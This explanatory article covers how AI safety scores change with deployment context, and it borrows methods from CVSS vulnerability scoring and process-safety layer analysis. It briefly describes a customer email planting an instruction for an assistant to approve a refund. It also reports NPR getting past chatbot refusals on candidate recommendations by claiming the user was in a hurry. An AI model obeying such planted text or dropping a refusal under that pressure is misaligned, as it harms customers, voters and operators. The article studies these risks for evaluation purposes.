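# Adjusting AI safety scores for tool access, autonomy, human review and retrieval

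## What a safety score measures and what a deployment changes

A safety evaluation tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a fixed list of cases. Testers send each case to the model and mark the response safe or unsafe by a mechanical rule, by hand, or with a second model as judge. The headline result is usually a share of cases, called the *unsafe rate* if it is the share in which the model behaved unsafely. The *base score* is the result, in whatever form, before anyone adjusts it for how the model will be used.

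Most such tests use what *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls "bare" models, which simply receive prompts and return responses. Companies usually deploy the model inside a *scaffold*, the software that prompts it, splits up tasks, calls tools and passes results on. They also add search, permissions, filters and sometimes a person who checks the output. The scaffold, these additions and the users make up the *deployment context*, which can make the same model safer (an employee catches a bad reply) or more dangerous (a bad reply triggers a payment). A *modifier* is a rule or number that changes the base score to reflect one feature of that context. The practical question is whether modifiers can be reliable enough to base a deployment decision on, or whether somebody has to test the deployed system itself.

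Companies already reason with modifiers, mostly without numbers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* reports that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time, respectively, in simulated conversations with people trying to run influence operations. It adds that the deployed models run with extra monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's text) to reduce the risk further. These safeguards are a modifier on the base scores, and the post gives the direction of their effect but not its size.

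The base score is itself uncertain because it depends partly on the test's format. Gringras found that a model scoring 90% on a multiple-choice test of social bias can score 99% on the same questions without the answer options. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of otherwise identical items changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The scoring methods also differed, since a program extracted the chosen option in one format and a model judged the free text in the other. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to measurement rather than to any change in the model's underlying safety. A modifier built from that comparison would only correct for differences in how safety was measured.

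### The retailer's assistant

In an invented example, a retailer's customer-service assistant answers questions in a chat window. Testers give it 1,000 cases and it behaves unsafely in 40, an unsafe rate of 4%. In some of those 40 it promises a refund that company rules forbid, and in others it reveals details of another customer's order. Even if the test is perfect, sampling error leaves a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 5.4%. The retailer now wants to turn the assistant into an agent that reads help pages and customer emails and, with staff approval, issues refunds.

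What should the 4% become? That depends on which of three quantities one has in mind.

### Unsafe rate, severity and capability

The unsafe rate measures how often the system fails, so it needs a denominator. A 4% failure rate across test cases doesn't mean that 4% of customers or refunds are affected. If a refund takes the agent five steps, and each step independently goes wrong 4% of the time, then 18.5% of refunds contain at least one error. This figure is higher because it counts refunds instead of steps, even though the model is no worse than before.

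Severity is a rating of how bad a failure would be, usually from 0 to 10. It is not a probability, so a severity of 8 does not mean that the failure happens 80% of the time. A failure with a high severity may never happen.

People most often mistake capability, or what a model can do, for safety when the model has tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects the metrics that researchers use for tool use. One of them, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives a system +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Another is the percentage of fully correct tool calls, meaning the right tool with the right parameters, or no call where the task required none. Both metrics are useful, but an assistant that pays out on a fraudulent request, using the right tool and parameters, could get full marks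 on either if the answer key counts fulfilling the request as correct.

Calling a system an "agent" also doesn't specify what the deployment has changed. OpenAI's definition, as Lassiter and Bent quote it, emphasizes doing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. The label may cover a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts over time, and these need different tests. A single score modifier for "being an agent" would have no fixed meaning, so a modifier has to apply to something more specific, such as tool access, autonomy, human review or retrieval.

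| Condition | Unsafe rate | Severity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Can rise, because there are new things to get wrong (amount, account); can fall where a lookup replaces a guess | Rises: a false promise becomes a real payment | Rises: the assistant can move money |
| Autonomy | Rises per task if more steps run unchecked and early errors feed later ones | Rises if errors pile up before anyone notices | Rises: longer jobs come within reach |
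| Human review | Falls for completed actions, if staff catch the bad ones | Falls if staff can stop or reverse a payment | Little change in the model; the system works more slowly |
| Retrieval | Falls where the help page has the right answer; rises where the page is stale or an email misleads the model | Little direct change, though a cited page can make a wrong answer more convincing | Rises: the assistant can answer from material outside its training |

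Several of these cells show effects in both directions, which makes it hard to put a single number in each. Retrieval is the clearest case. The retailer's own help pages and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, but the retailer controls only the help pages. An email might contain a sentence telling the assistant to approve the refund at once. Basing answers on supplied documents (*retrieval grounding*) could therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, depending on who wrote the documents.

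Human review can reduce the number of bad refunds paid without changing what the model proposes. If the agent proposes a bad refund in 4% of cases and staff stop three out of four of them, the rate of bad refunds paid is 1%, while the rate proposed is still 4%. Either can legitimately be called the unsafe rate, but a retailer who quotes the 1% should say that it depends on staff review, because it will rise if staff stop reading carefully.

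### Which arithmetic a score allows

On an *ordinal* scale only the order of the numbers means anything. On a *ratio* scale equal steps are equal and zero means none of the thing, so "twice as much" makes sense. Money is on a ratio scale. So is an unsafe rate: 8% is twice 4%. Severity ratings are mostly ordinal. A panel that gives a leaked address a 4 and an emptied bank account an 8 has agreed that the emptied account is worse, but nobody has measured that it is twice as bad. (The best-known severity score is CVSS, which security teams use for software vulnerabilities.)

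This matters when someone multiplies a failure rate by a severity rating. Suppose version A of the retailer's agent fails in 4% of cases at severity 8, and version B fails in 10% of cases at severity 3. The products are 0.32 and 0.30, so A looks worse. If the panel had rated A's failures 7 instead of 8, the severities would be in the same order and both versions would behave exactly as before, but A's product would drop to 0.28 and B would look worse. Adding has the same problem, since "plus 2 for tool access" makes sense only if the step from 3 to 5 is as big as the step from 7 to 9.

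Replacing the rating with a quantity, such as money, solves this problem. If A's failures cost $200 each and B's cost $30, the expected losses are $8 and $3 per case, and converting both to euros doesn't change the comparison. This method doesn't work for failures that have no sensible price, which include quite a few safety failures.

Unsafe rates do permit multiplication, but they have a ceiling at 100%. Tripling a 4% risk gives 12%. Tripling a 40% risk gives 120%, which is impossible. The usual repair is to work with *odds*, the probability divided by one minus the probability. At 4% the odds are 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 24. Triple them and they are 1 to 8. Converted back into a probability, that is 1/9, or 11.1%. At 40% the odds are 2 to 3; tripled, 2 to 1; converted back, 66.7%. In general, if *p* is the base unsafe rate and *k* is the *odds ratio* (the factor by which a condition multiplies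 the odds), the adjusted rate is

*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

and for any positive *k* this stays between 0 and 1.

| Base unsafe rate | Add 8 points | Triple the risk | Triple the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 2.9% |
| 4% | 12% | 12% | 11.1% |
| 40% | 48% | 120% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 103% | 285% | 98.3% |

All three methods roughly agree when a model fails 4% of the time, so a team could calibrate a modifier on that model, see it work, and get meaningless results on the next one. At low failure rates, tripling the risk and tripling the odds give nearly the same result, but adding eight points can give a very different one. It raises a failure rate of 1% to 9%, though it is a small change for a model that fails 40% of the time.

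Another, perhaps more useful, advantage of odds is that a modifier gives the same result whether one counts safe or unsafe responses. Tripling the odds of an unsafe response is the same as dividing the odds of a safe one by three. Rates don't work this way. Many benchmarks report the share of *safe* responses, so the same assistant might appear as 96% safe. Tripling its unsafe rate lowers its safe share to 88%, a proportional cut of about 8%. The same proportional cut would take a model that is 60% safe to 55% safe, but tripling that model's unsafe rate would make it 120% unsafe, which is impossible.

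The choice of method also matters for published findings. Gringras's jump from 90% to 99% on the bias test is a gain of nine points, a fall in the unsafe rate to a tenth of its former value, and a fall in the odds to an eleventh. Applied to the retailer's 4%, these give −5%, 0.4% and 0.38% respectively. Gringras gives most effects in percentage points, which works well for describing an experiment, but a reader who wants to reuse such an effect elsewhere also needs the starting rate.

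Adjusting a score by multiplying its odds always gives a probability between 0 and 1, but that probability may still be wrong. A condition's odds ratio may vary between models or with the starting rate, so whether it stays constant has to be tested. Odds ratios are also easy to misread. If the starting rate is 40%, tripling the odds raises it to about 67%, which is only 1.67 times the risk.

Multiplying a base failure rate can't account for a failure that was impossible in the base test, whether the scale is risk or odds. The retailer's 1,000 chat cases contain no refund sent to the wrong account, because the assistant couldn't send refunds. The base rate for that failure is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any factor. Including the new failure requires an added term, whose size must be based on a test of an agent that does issue refunds, data from a similar system, or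 a guess.

### The dispute over chatbots' voting answers

In the autumn of 2026, a company and the testers of its product disagreed publicly about whether a test result applied to the product people use. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI products before the November midterm elections. Gardner (2026) announced interim results on October 26 in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By then the testers had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races, using question wording taken directly from Google's autocomplete searches.

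In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The 5.9% figure applies a severity threshold that excludes more than half of the errors. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

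NPR reported the findings on November 2 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through the API, the interface developers use to send text to a model from their own software. IFPG replied that it had run its own comparison of Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

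In the terms above, Anthropic proposed a modifier below 1 and IFPG proposed one of about 1. As reported, neither reply included a number.

Anthropic's objection is plausible on its face. On Claude.ai, its consumer app, Anthropic shows a banner that directs people with questions about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting resource, and Claude can search the web for events after its training data ends. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), in an update of October 20, describes a comparable addition, a feed of registration deadlines and voting locations that now runs inside ChatGPT. Features like these are relevant context that a test of a bare model would miss.

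Still, IFPG had the better evidence, since it had at least run the comparison, while Anthropic offered only a possibility. But a finding of "comparable" results can miss a real difference if the sample is small. With 300 answers from each route and about a third of them wrong, a true difference of seven points could easily be mistaken for chance. The two sides may also have been talking about different things. Suppose Claude gives an old registration deadline through both routes, but on the web a banner above the answer links to the correct one. A comparison of answer texts would find no difference, yet the voter on the web has a better chance of registering in time. The banner would reduce the harm without changing the unsafe rate of the text. A fair test of Anthropic's objection would put the same questions through both routes on the same days and score the whole screen as well as the text.

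The choice of questions also affected the figures. Across all its questions, not just those on voting logistics, IFPG found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that an earlier Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. The two studies used different questions and dates, and the products they tested only partly overlap, so the sevenfold gap doesn't measure improvement between May and October, and neither figure should be treated as the base score for election questions. Results also varied by language. In IFPG's study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English, so a deployment with many Spanish-speaking users has a different context even if the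 software is the same.

NPR also ran a small test of its own with five chatbots, all of which at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts four of the five produced lists for at least some of its invented voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection can be true without contradicting NPR's result, which shows how the chatbots responded when pushed but not how often users push them.

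In a one-week sample from September, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting of any kind, and about 0.01% were requests for whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting accounted for more than 5% on Election Day. The share of conversations in which Claude could get a voting answer wrong therefore grew about tenfold in six weeks. If the unsafe rate per question stayed the same, the share of all conversations containing a wrong voting answer also grew about tenfold.

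## How CVSS adjusts a vulnerability score for its surroundings

Neither side in the voting dispute quantified the difference between the API and the web app. Software security has a published procedure for scoring such differences, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), first released in 2005. CVSS rates the severity of a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. The organization running the software can then adjust the rating to fit its own setup. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US nonprofit, owns the system and publishes its rules.

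FIRST's specification for version 3.1, released in 2019, sorts the inputs, or "metrics", into three groups. *Base* metrics describe the flaw itself: where an attacker must be, how hard the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether another person must do something such as open a file, and how much damage follows. Damage means loss of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone alters data) or availability (the system stops working). The vendor or a third party usually sets these values, assuming a reasonable worst case across everyone who runs the product. *Temporal* metrics cover what changes over time, such as whether working attack code exists and whether the vendor has issued a patch. The user sets the *environmental* metrics, knowing where the software sits and what depends on it.

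A user can make two kinds of environmental change. The first is to override a base value. In FIRST's example, a service runs with administrator rights by default, so an attacker who takes it over can do anything. A company that runs it with reduced rights can lower all three damage values from high to low. An override can also raise the score. If a function normally requires administrator rights but a company has left it open to everybody, the company changes "privileges required" from high to none. This raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8 if the flaw is otherwise easy to exploit over the network and all three damage values are high.

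The second kind is a *security requirement*, a rating of how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability on that system would harm the organization. A low, medium or high rating multiplies the matching damage value by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, respectively.

### The version 3.1 equations

Each metric value has a fixed number attached. An attack over the network counts 0.85, one from an adjacent network 0.62, one that needs local access 0.55 and one that needs physical contact 0.2. High damage counts 0.56 and low damage 0.22. With M for a modified value and R for a requirement, the damage part (the "modified impact sub-score", or MISS) is

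MISS = min[1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA), 0.915]

where C, I and A are confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the damage stays within one security authority, such as a single operating system ("scope unchanged"), the rest is

Modified impact = 6.42 × MISS

Modified exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Environmental score = Roundup{Roundup[min(modified impact + modified exploitability, 10)] × temporal factors}

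The exploitability calculation uses the modified values of all four inputs, and Roundup rounds up to the next tenth. If the modified impact is zero or less, the score is zero. When damage can cross into another security authority, the modified impact becomes 7.52 × (MISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9731 × MISS − 0.02)¹³, and the sum of modified impact and modified exploitability is multiplied by 1.08 before the cap at 10.

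A flaw scores 9.8, or "critical", if an attacker can exploit it over the network without special conditions, a login or anyone else's help, and the attack causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability within one security authority. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

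Now suppose one company runs the software on a network segment that outsiders cannot reach, in a setup where the attack works only if an employee opens a file, and keeps nothing important there. It sets the attack vector to adjacent, user interaction to required and all three security requirements to low. The impact falls to 6.42 × (1 − 0.72³) = 4.02 and the exploitability to 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.07. The sum is 6.09 and the score 6.1, or "medium". Making the changes separately gives these results:

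| Change | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| Attack vector to adjacent | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| User interaction to required | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| Both of these | 5.87 | 2.07 | 8.0 |
| Three requirements to low | 4.02 | 3.89 | 8.0 |
| All five | 4.02 | 2.07 | 6.1 |

The effect of an edit depends on the other inputs, which is called an *interaction*. Moving the attacker to an adjacent network lowers this flaw's score by a full point, but if the flaw had required administrator rights, the same edit would lower it only from 7.2 to 6.8. The equation accounts for this automatically because it multiplies the exploitability inputs together, whereas a fixed one-point deduction for an isolated network would not.

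Rating a system as more important can also leave the score unchanged. Setting all three requirements to high leaves this flaw at 9.8, because the damage part of the score is already at its maximum.

Unlike the user's description of the environment, the temporal factors in version 3.1 multiply the whole score, and none of them exceeds 1. If only proof-of-concept attack code exists (0.94) and the vendor has released an official patch (0.95), the 9.8 becomes 8.8 and the 6.1 becomes 5.5.

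### Version 4.0 replaces the equation with a ranking

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) renames the temporal group to "threat" and reduces it to one metric. The user sets this metric, which describes how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. Environmental overrides work as before, except that a user can now also mark a flaw whose exploitation could injure people.

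The larger change is in how the inputs become a score. The metrics allow about 15 million combinations of base, threat and environmental values, which FIRST's special interest group for CVSS sorted into 270 sets of roughly equal severity. That total comes from multiplying the number of levels in five properties: three for ease of access, two for difficulty of the attack, five for damage to the vulnerable system (together with how much the user cares about it), three for damage to other systems, and three for exploit maturity.

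Experts then compared combinations representing the sets, and the group used those comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe. To keep the labels compatible with version 3, the group asked experts where the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical should fall. It then spread the sets over the scores available in each band, producing a lookup table with one score per set.

The flaw in the company example would now move to a different set. It starts at the most severe level for access because an attacker can exploit it over the network without a login or any user action. If an attack instead needs adjacent access and a user action, the flaw drops to the middle level. The low requirements move it from the first to the second of the five levels for damage. The table gives the score for the new set.

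That score belongs to the most severe combination in the set, and interpolation places the others below it. For each property, the calculator finds the gap between the set's score and the score of the next set down. It then takes a share of that gap proportional to the number of single-step changes between the combination and the top of its set. If the set scores 8.0, the next one down scores 7.0, and the combination is a quarter of the way down, that property contributes 0.25. The calculator averages these contributions, leaving out any property with no lower set, and subtracts the average from the set's score. FIRST intended the deductions to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

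Version 4.0 also changed how CVSS treats blank fields. In version 3.1 a blank security requirement counts as medium, which has no effect on the score, but in version 4.0 it counts as high. A blank exploit maturity counts as "attacked", as if people were already exploiting the flaw. Version 4.0 uses these defaults because the base score already assumes a reasonable worst case, and missing information shouldn't make a system look safer. A company that knows nothing about its own systems therefore gets the high score, and can lower it by finding out more.

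This default isn't a true upper limit, though. A blank override copies the vendor's base value even when an installation is worse than the vendor assumed, as with the function left open to everybody.

### The objection to the arithmetic

CVSS metrics are ordinal categories, and their order doesn't determine that a network attack should be assigned 0.85 and an adjacent-network attack 0.62. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) objected that version 3 converts such categories into numbers and calculates with them without justifying the numbers or the equation. The numbers also equate unrelated protections. In the table above, moving the attacker to an adjacent network and requiring an employee to open a file each lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8 because both replace 0.85 with 0.62, but nobody has measured whether the two protections are equally valuable.

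How the constants were chosen supports the objection. The special interest group described a set of real vulnerabilities, gave each a severity label, and worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to tune a formula until most scores fell in the right severity bands. FIRST accepted errors of up to half a point. So the constants are fitting parameters, and 0.62 doesn't represent a probability or a share of attackers.

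Several people who maintain CVSS replied in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), with Spring, the critic, as second author. They agreed that such math is invalid in most cases. They argued that it is still acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities, because a ranking can be right even when the formula behind it has no meaning, though the ranking has to be tested.

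To test the CVSS scores, twelve experts from the special interest group compared 66 combinations of base values that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. A voting procedure merged their rankings into one. The researchers then looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that was fully consistent with the merged ranking. The CVSS scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Of the 66 combinations, 65 had the same severity band in both sets. The exception is the 6.8 from the example above, an adjacent-network flaw that requires administrator rights. CVSS rates it "medium", but its score in the consistent set is 7.2, which is "high".

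This is a decent answer for a team deciding what to patch first, but the scores are ordinal, so a 6.1 is not "38% less severe" than a 9.8. Mell and colleagues measured agreement with the maintainers' opinion, so their test can't show whether that opinion predicts actual harm. They did not test the environmental equations, so the evidence behind the 9.8 does not apply to the 6.1.

Version 4.0 addresses part of the objection. Its experts ranked combinations that include the environmental and threat values, so the adjusted scores now rest on the same kind of judgment as the base scores. Its contributors include Spring, Householder and Manion, who helped write the 2021 critique. The interpolation still averages differences between scores, but only for small steps within a set.

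Sasha Romanosky, who worked on the original CVSS, defended the numbers in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* by arguing that any conversion of qualitative values into numbers will be imperfect. CERT/CC, the security center at Carnegie Mellon University where Spring worked, instead set out design goals for managing vulnerabilities that keep the inputs and outputs qualitative, with a decision as the output. This avoids the arithmetic problem but gives a coarser ranking.

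### Few users seem to go past the base score

Everything so far assumes that somebody fills in the environmental fields. Informed opinion, though not survey data, suggests that most organizations haven't. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, wrote before version 4.0 was released that only one metric group had been in practical use, mainly because the optional ones took time and staff. A practitioner quoted in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* expected the new user-supplied fields to go unused for the same reason, which would leave companies with the supplier's score. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, an earlier paper from Manion's institute argued that too many organizations judge their own risk by base scores.

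Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat told CyberScoop that regulators and auditors apply the national database's worst-case score to everyone and demand fixes for everything above some level. An organization that has adjusted a vulnerability's score from 9.8 to 6.1 may therefore have to patch it as if it were still a 9.8, which leaves little reason to adjust the next score.

FIRST responds that the work is mostly a one-off. Its representative Dave Dugal told README that a company can assess an environment once and apply the result to every score it receives. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* "strongly recommends" adding threat and environmental values and explains how to start in stages. But a one-time description of an environment can go out of date, and a company-wide one may be too coarse, as a large study from October 2026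 found.

### An AI agent re-grades 9,967 cloud findings

Cloud security products check a company's servers, storage and permissions against rules and report each violation as a "finding" with a severity. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, looked at 599 such rules and 99,073 findings. Each rule's findings all had the same severity, regardless of where they occurred. They then had an AI agent, built at their company Sola Security, investigate 9,967 findings that two commercial products had graded "high" in eight production environments.

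For each finding, the agent proposes a way an attacker might exploit the problem, then looks for evidence for or against it in the flagged resource, the resources connected to it and data from other security products. For example, suppose a firewall rule admits traffic from any address to an administrative port. If the agent finds that the rule applies only to load balancers without a public address, it lowers the finding from high to medium. It doesn't lower it further because someone inside the network could still get through. A protection counts only if it blocks the attack in question. Encrypting stored files doesn't help when the storage is public, since anyone allowed to read it receives the decrypted data. The agent also doesn't treat a search that returns nothing as evidence of safety.

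The agent changed the grade of 75.1% of the findings, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%. Part of that imbalance comes from the design. A "high" finding can fall to any of three grades but rise only to one. The agent can also lower a grade after observing a single protective property, but to raise one it needs positive evidence of greater danger and must check that no firewall or similar barrier stands in the way. An organization that worries more about missed dangers than about wasted effort might want the opposite rule.

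For 62 of 138 rules, some findings' scores went down and others went up. For 57 of those 62, both happened within a single environment. A fixed correction for each rule would therefore get many findings wrong, as would one for each company. In 49% of cases, the deciding fact lay outside the flagged resource, and in 19.2% it appeared only in another product's data.

To test whether the agent's facts were right, Goldberg and Engelberg had separate software read them again directly from the live cloud systems, bypassing the database the agent had used. The check confirmed 99.4% of the findings it could decide. If every live finding it could not check is counted as wrong, the lower bound is 81.8%. The check covered one of the two products and five types of resource.

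The agent can still assign the wrong grade when its facts are correct. For example, it may establish that a server has no public address but miss another way in, and the study didn't measure how often it overlooked something decisive. The study also had no records of actual attacks, so it can't show whether attackers exploit findings with raised grades more often than those with lowered grades. It does establish that checking the surroundings changes most grades and that software can do the checking at scale, which weakens the old excuse that it takes too many people.

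### What carries over to AI

The software-security organization OWASP has already extended CVSS to AI agents. The most useful feature to borrow is probably the form of the environmental modifier. It changes a named input, such as "attack vector: network" to "attack vector: adjacent", so a second assessor can look at the network and judge whether the change is justified. Assessors do disagree about CVSS values, but they can see which value they disagree about. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with CVSS users in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. If the retailer's team instead multiplied its agent's score by 0.6 for "good controls", a reviewer would have no specific input to check.

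CVSS's reporting rules are also worth copying. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string of values behind it. Version 4.0 adds labels that show which metrics a score uses. CVSS-B means base metrics alone, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE adds threat metrics as well. In the voting dispute, similar labels would have let readers see whether a figure applied to the model behind the API or the product on the website.

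User interaction, the CVSS input closest to human review, carries over badly to AI safety scores because in version 3.1 it records only whether someone other than the attacker has to act. A refund agent that needs a staff member's approval would get the same score reduction whether the staff member reads every request or approves them all without looking.

An unsafe rate also has no inputs to edit unless the testers recorded each failure. Suppose the retailer's assistant promised a forbidden refund in 30 of its 40 failures and revealed someone else's order in the other 10. If the retailer blocks access to other customers' orders, those 10 failures can't happen, and the rate falls from 4% to 3%, provided the block doesn't change the assistant's other behavior. An auditor can confirm that the block is in place. A modifier of 0.75 for "restricted data access" would give the same 3%. But it would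 also give 3% to a second assistant whose 40 failures were all forbidden refunds, even though the block would prevent none of them.

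## How safety engineering gives credit for protective layers

Blocking the retailer's assistant from other customers' orders prevents those 10 failures only if the block works every time. Engineers who design chemical plants, reactors and cars assume that every protection will sometimes fail. They give each protective layer a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed, and use it to estimate how often accidents will still happen. Unlike a CVSS score, the resulting rate, such as one accident in 10,000 years, can be multiplied and has a meaning outside the scoring system.

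### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) general standard for electronic safety equipment, deals with *safety functions*, which are specific actions such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what a function must do from the required probability that it does so satisfactorily. A *safety integrity level* (SIL) expresses that required probability as one of four bands.

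| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The risk reduction is one divided by the probability of failure. A function that fails once in 200 demands cuts the accident rate by a factor of 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.

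A SIL is a requirement on how often one protective function may fail to stop a problem, not a grade for a whole plant or product. The retailer's 4% unsafe rate falls numerically inside the SIL 1 band, but calling the assistant "SIL 1" would make no sense, because the 4% is how often the assistant causes a problem.

For hardware, the probability of failure comes largely from hidden faults. A valve can rust shut months before anyone needs it, and nobody finds out until the next test. If such faults arise at a rate of λ per year and staff test the valve every T years, it is out of action about λT/2 of the time on average. With λ at 0.02, yearly tests give a probability of failure of 0.01, and six-monthly tests give 0.005. The credit therefore depends on the maintenance schedule and shrinks if the tests stop.

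The bands in the table apply to functions called on no more than about once a year. For functions called on more often, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour instead. If the retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and proposes a bad refund in 4% of them, its checks would have to catch 4,000 bad proposals a year. A check that misses one in 200 would still let 20 through.

### Layer of protection analysis

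Process companies combine several protections with *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), which Kazarians and Busby, in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, describe as a simplified way to quantify risk. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* contains a suitable case. A controller watches the liquid level in a vessel and closes a valve if the level gets too low, which keeps the pressure from reaching equipment downstream. With invented numbers, the analysis goes like this:

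1. Pick one cause and one consequence. Here the controller fails and the downstream equipment bursts.
2. Estimate how often the cause occurs, say once in 10 years, or 0.1 per year.
3. List the layers that qualify for credit. A low-level alarm, with an operator who responds to it, fails 10% of the time. A relief valve downstream fails 1% of the time.
4. Multiply. 0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 gives 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.
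5. Compare the result with the company's limit. If the company tolerates one burst in 500,000 years, the result is 50 times too high. It needs another layer that fails at most 2% of the time, which is a SIL 1 requirement.

Deciding which layers qualify is the hard part. According to *Spotlight on Safety*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a layer must be effective (it prevents the consequence in question when it works), auditable, and independent of both the initiating event and the other layers' components. GE's alarm qualifies because it has its own hardware and connections to the vessel, and staff can inspect it routinely.

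Suppose instead that the alarm shared a level sensor with the controller. A sensor fault that caused the controller to fail would also disable the alarm, so the alarm would earn no credit. The burst rate would rise to once in 1,000 years, and the extra layer could fail at most 0.2% of the time, which is SIL 2. But if the controller failed because its valve stuck, the alarm would still work. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that a safeguard may count in one scenario and not in another, and that mistakes in deciding which safeguards qualify are common.

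Analysts sometimes also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that anybody is near the equipment when it bursts. These modifiers, too, may not be independent of the other factors. If the alarm sends an operator out to look at the vessel, people are more likely to be nearby if it then bursts.

Engineers give little credit to an alarm that depends on a person, because the operator has to notice the alarm, work out what it means and act before it is too late. They conventionally assume at least a 10% chance that the alarm and the human response together will fail. GE counts its alarm as capable if it is available at least 90% of the time.

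The retailer's staff stop three out of four bad refunds, so their failure probability is 25%, which is too high to earn even that credit. Suppose customers send 200 forged receipts a year and the agent proposes a refund for 30% of them. If staff miss a quarter of those proposals, the retailer pays 15 forged claims a year. Adding a payment rule that rejects any refund without a matching return in the warehouse records, and fails 2% of the time, would cut this to 0.3 a year. The rule deserves separate credit because it relies on the warehouse database rather than the customer's email. The staff's independence is doubtful if they see only the agent's summary of the email, and their review can't prevent a bad refund if the agent pays it before they look.

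LOPA also covers only the scenarios the analysts listed, at the size they assumed. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In September 2008, an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow rate well above that of the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. The list is harder to write for an AI agent because customers can type anything.

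### When layers fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that in generative AI "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." If the layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. For example, two layers that each miss 10% of bad refunds together miss 1%.

A *common-cause failure* is one event that defeats several layers at once. The standard "beta-factor" model assumes that a share β of each layer's failures has a common cause. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

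β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* at 10% and β at a tenth, the common part is 1% and the independent part is 9% squared, or 0.81%. The total is about 1.8%, almost twice the independent figure. The gap grows as the layers improve:

| Each layer fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
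| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 |

So a company can spend a lot of money making two layers ten times better and lose most of the expected benefit. Extra layers don't help much either if the common cause defeats them too. A third 10% layer lowers the 1.8% only to 1.07%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%.

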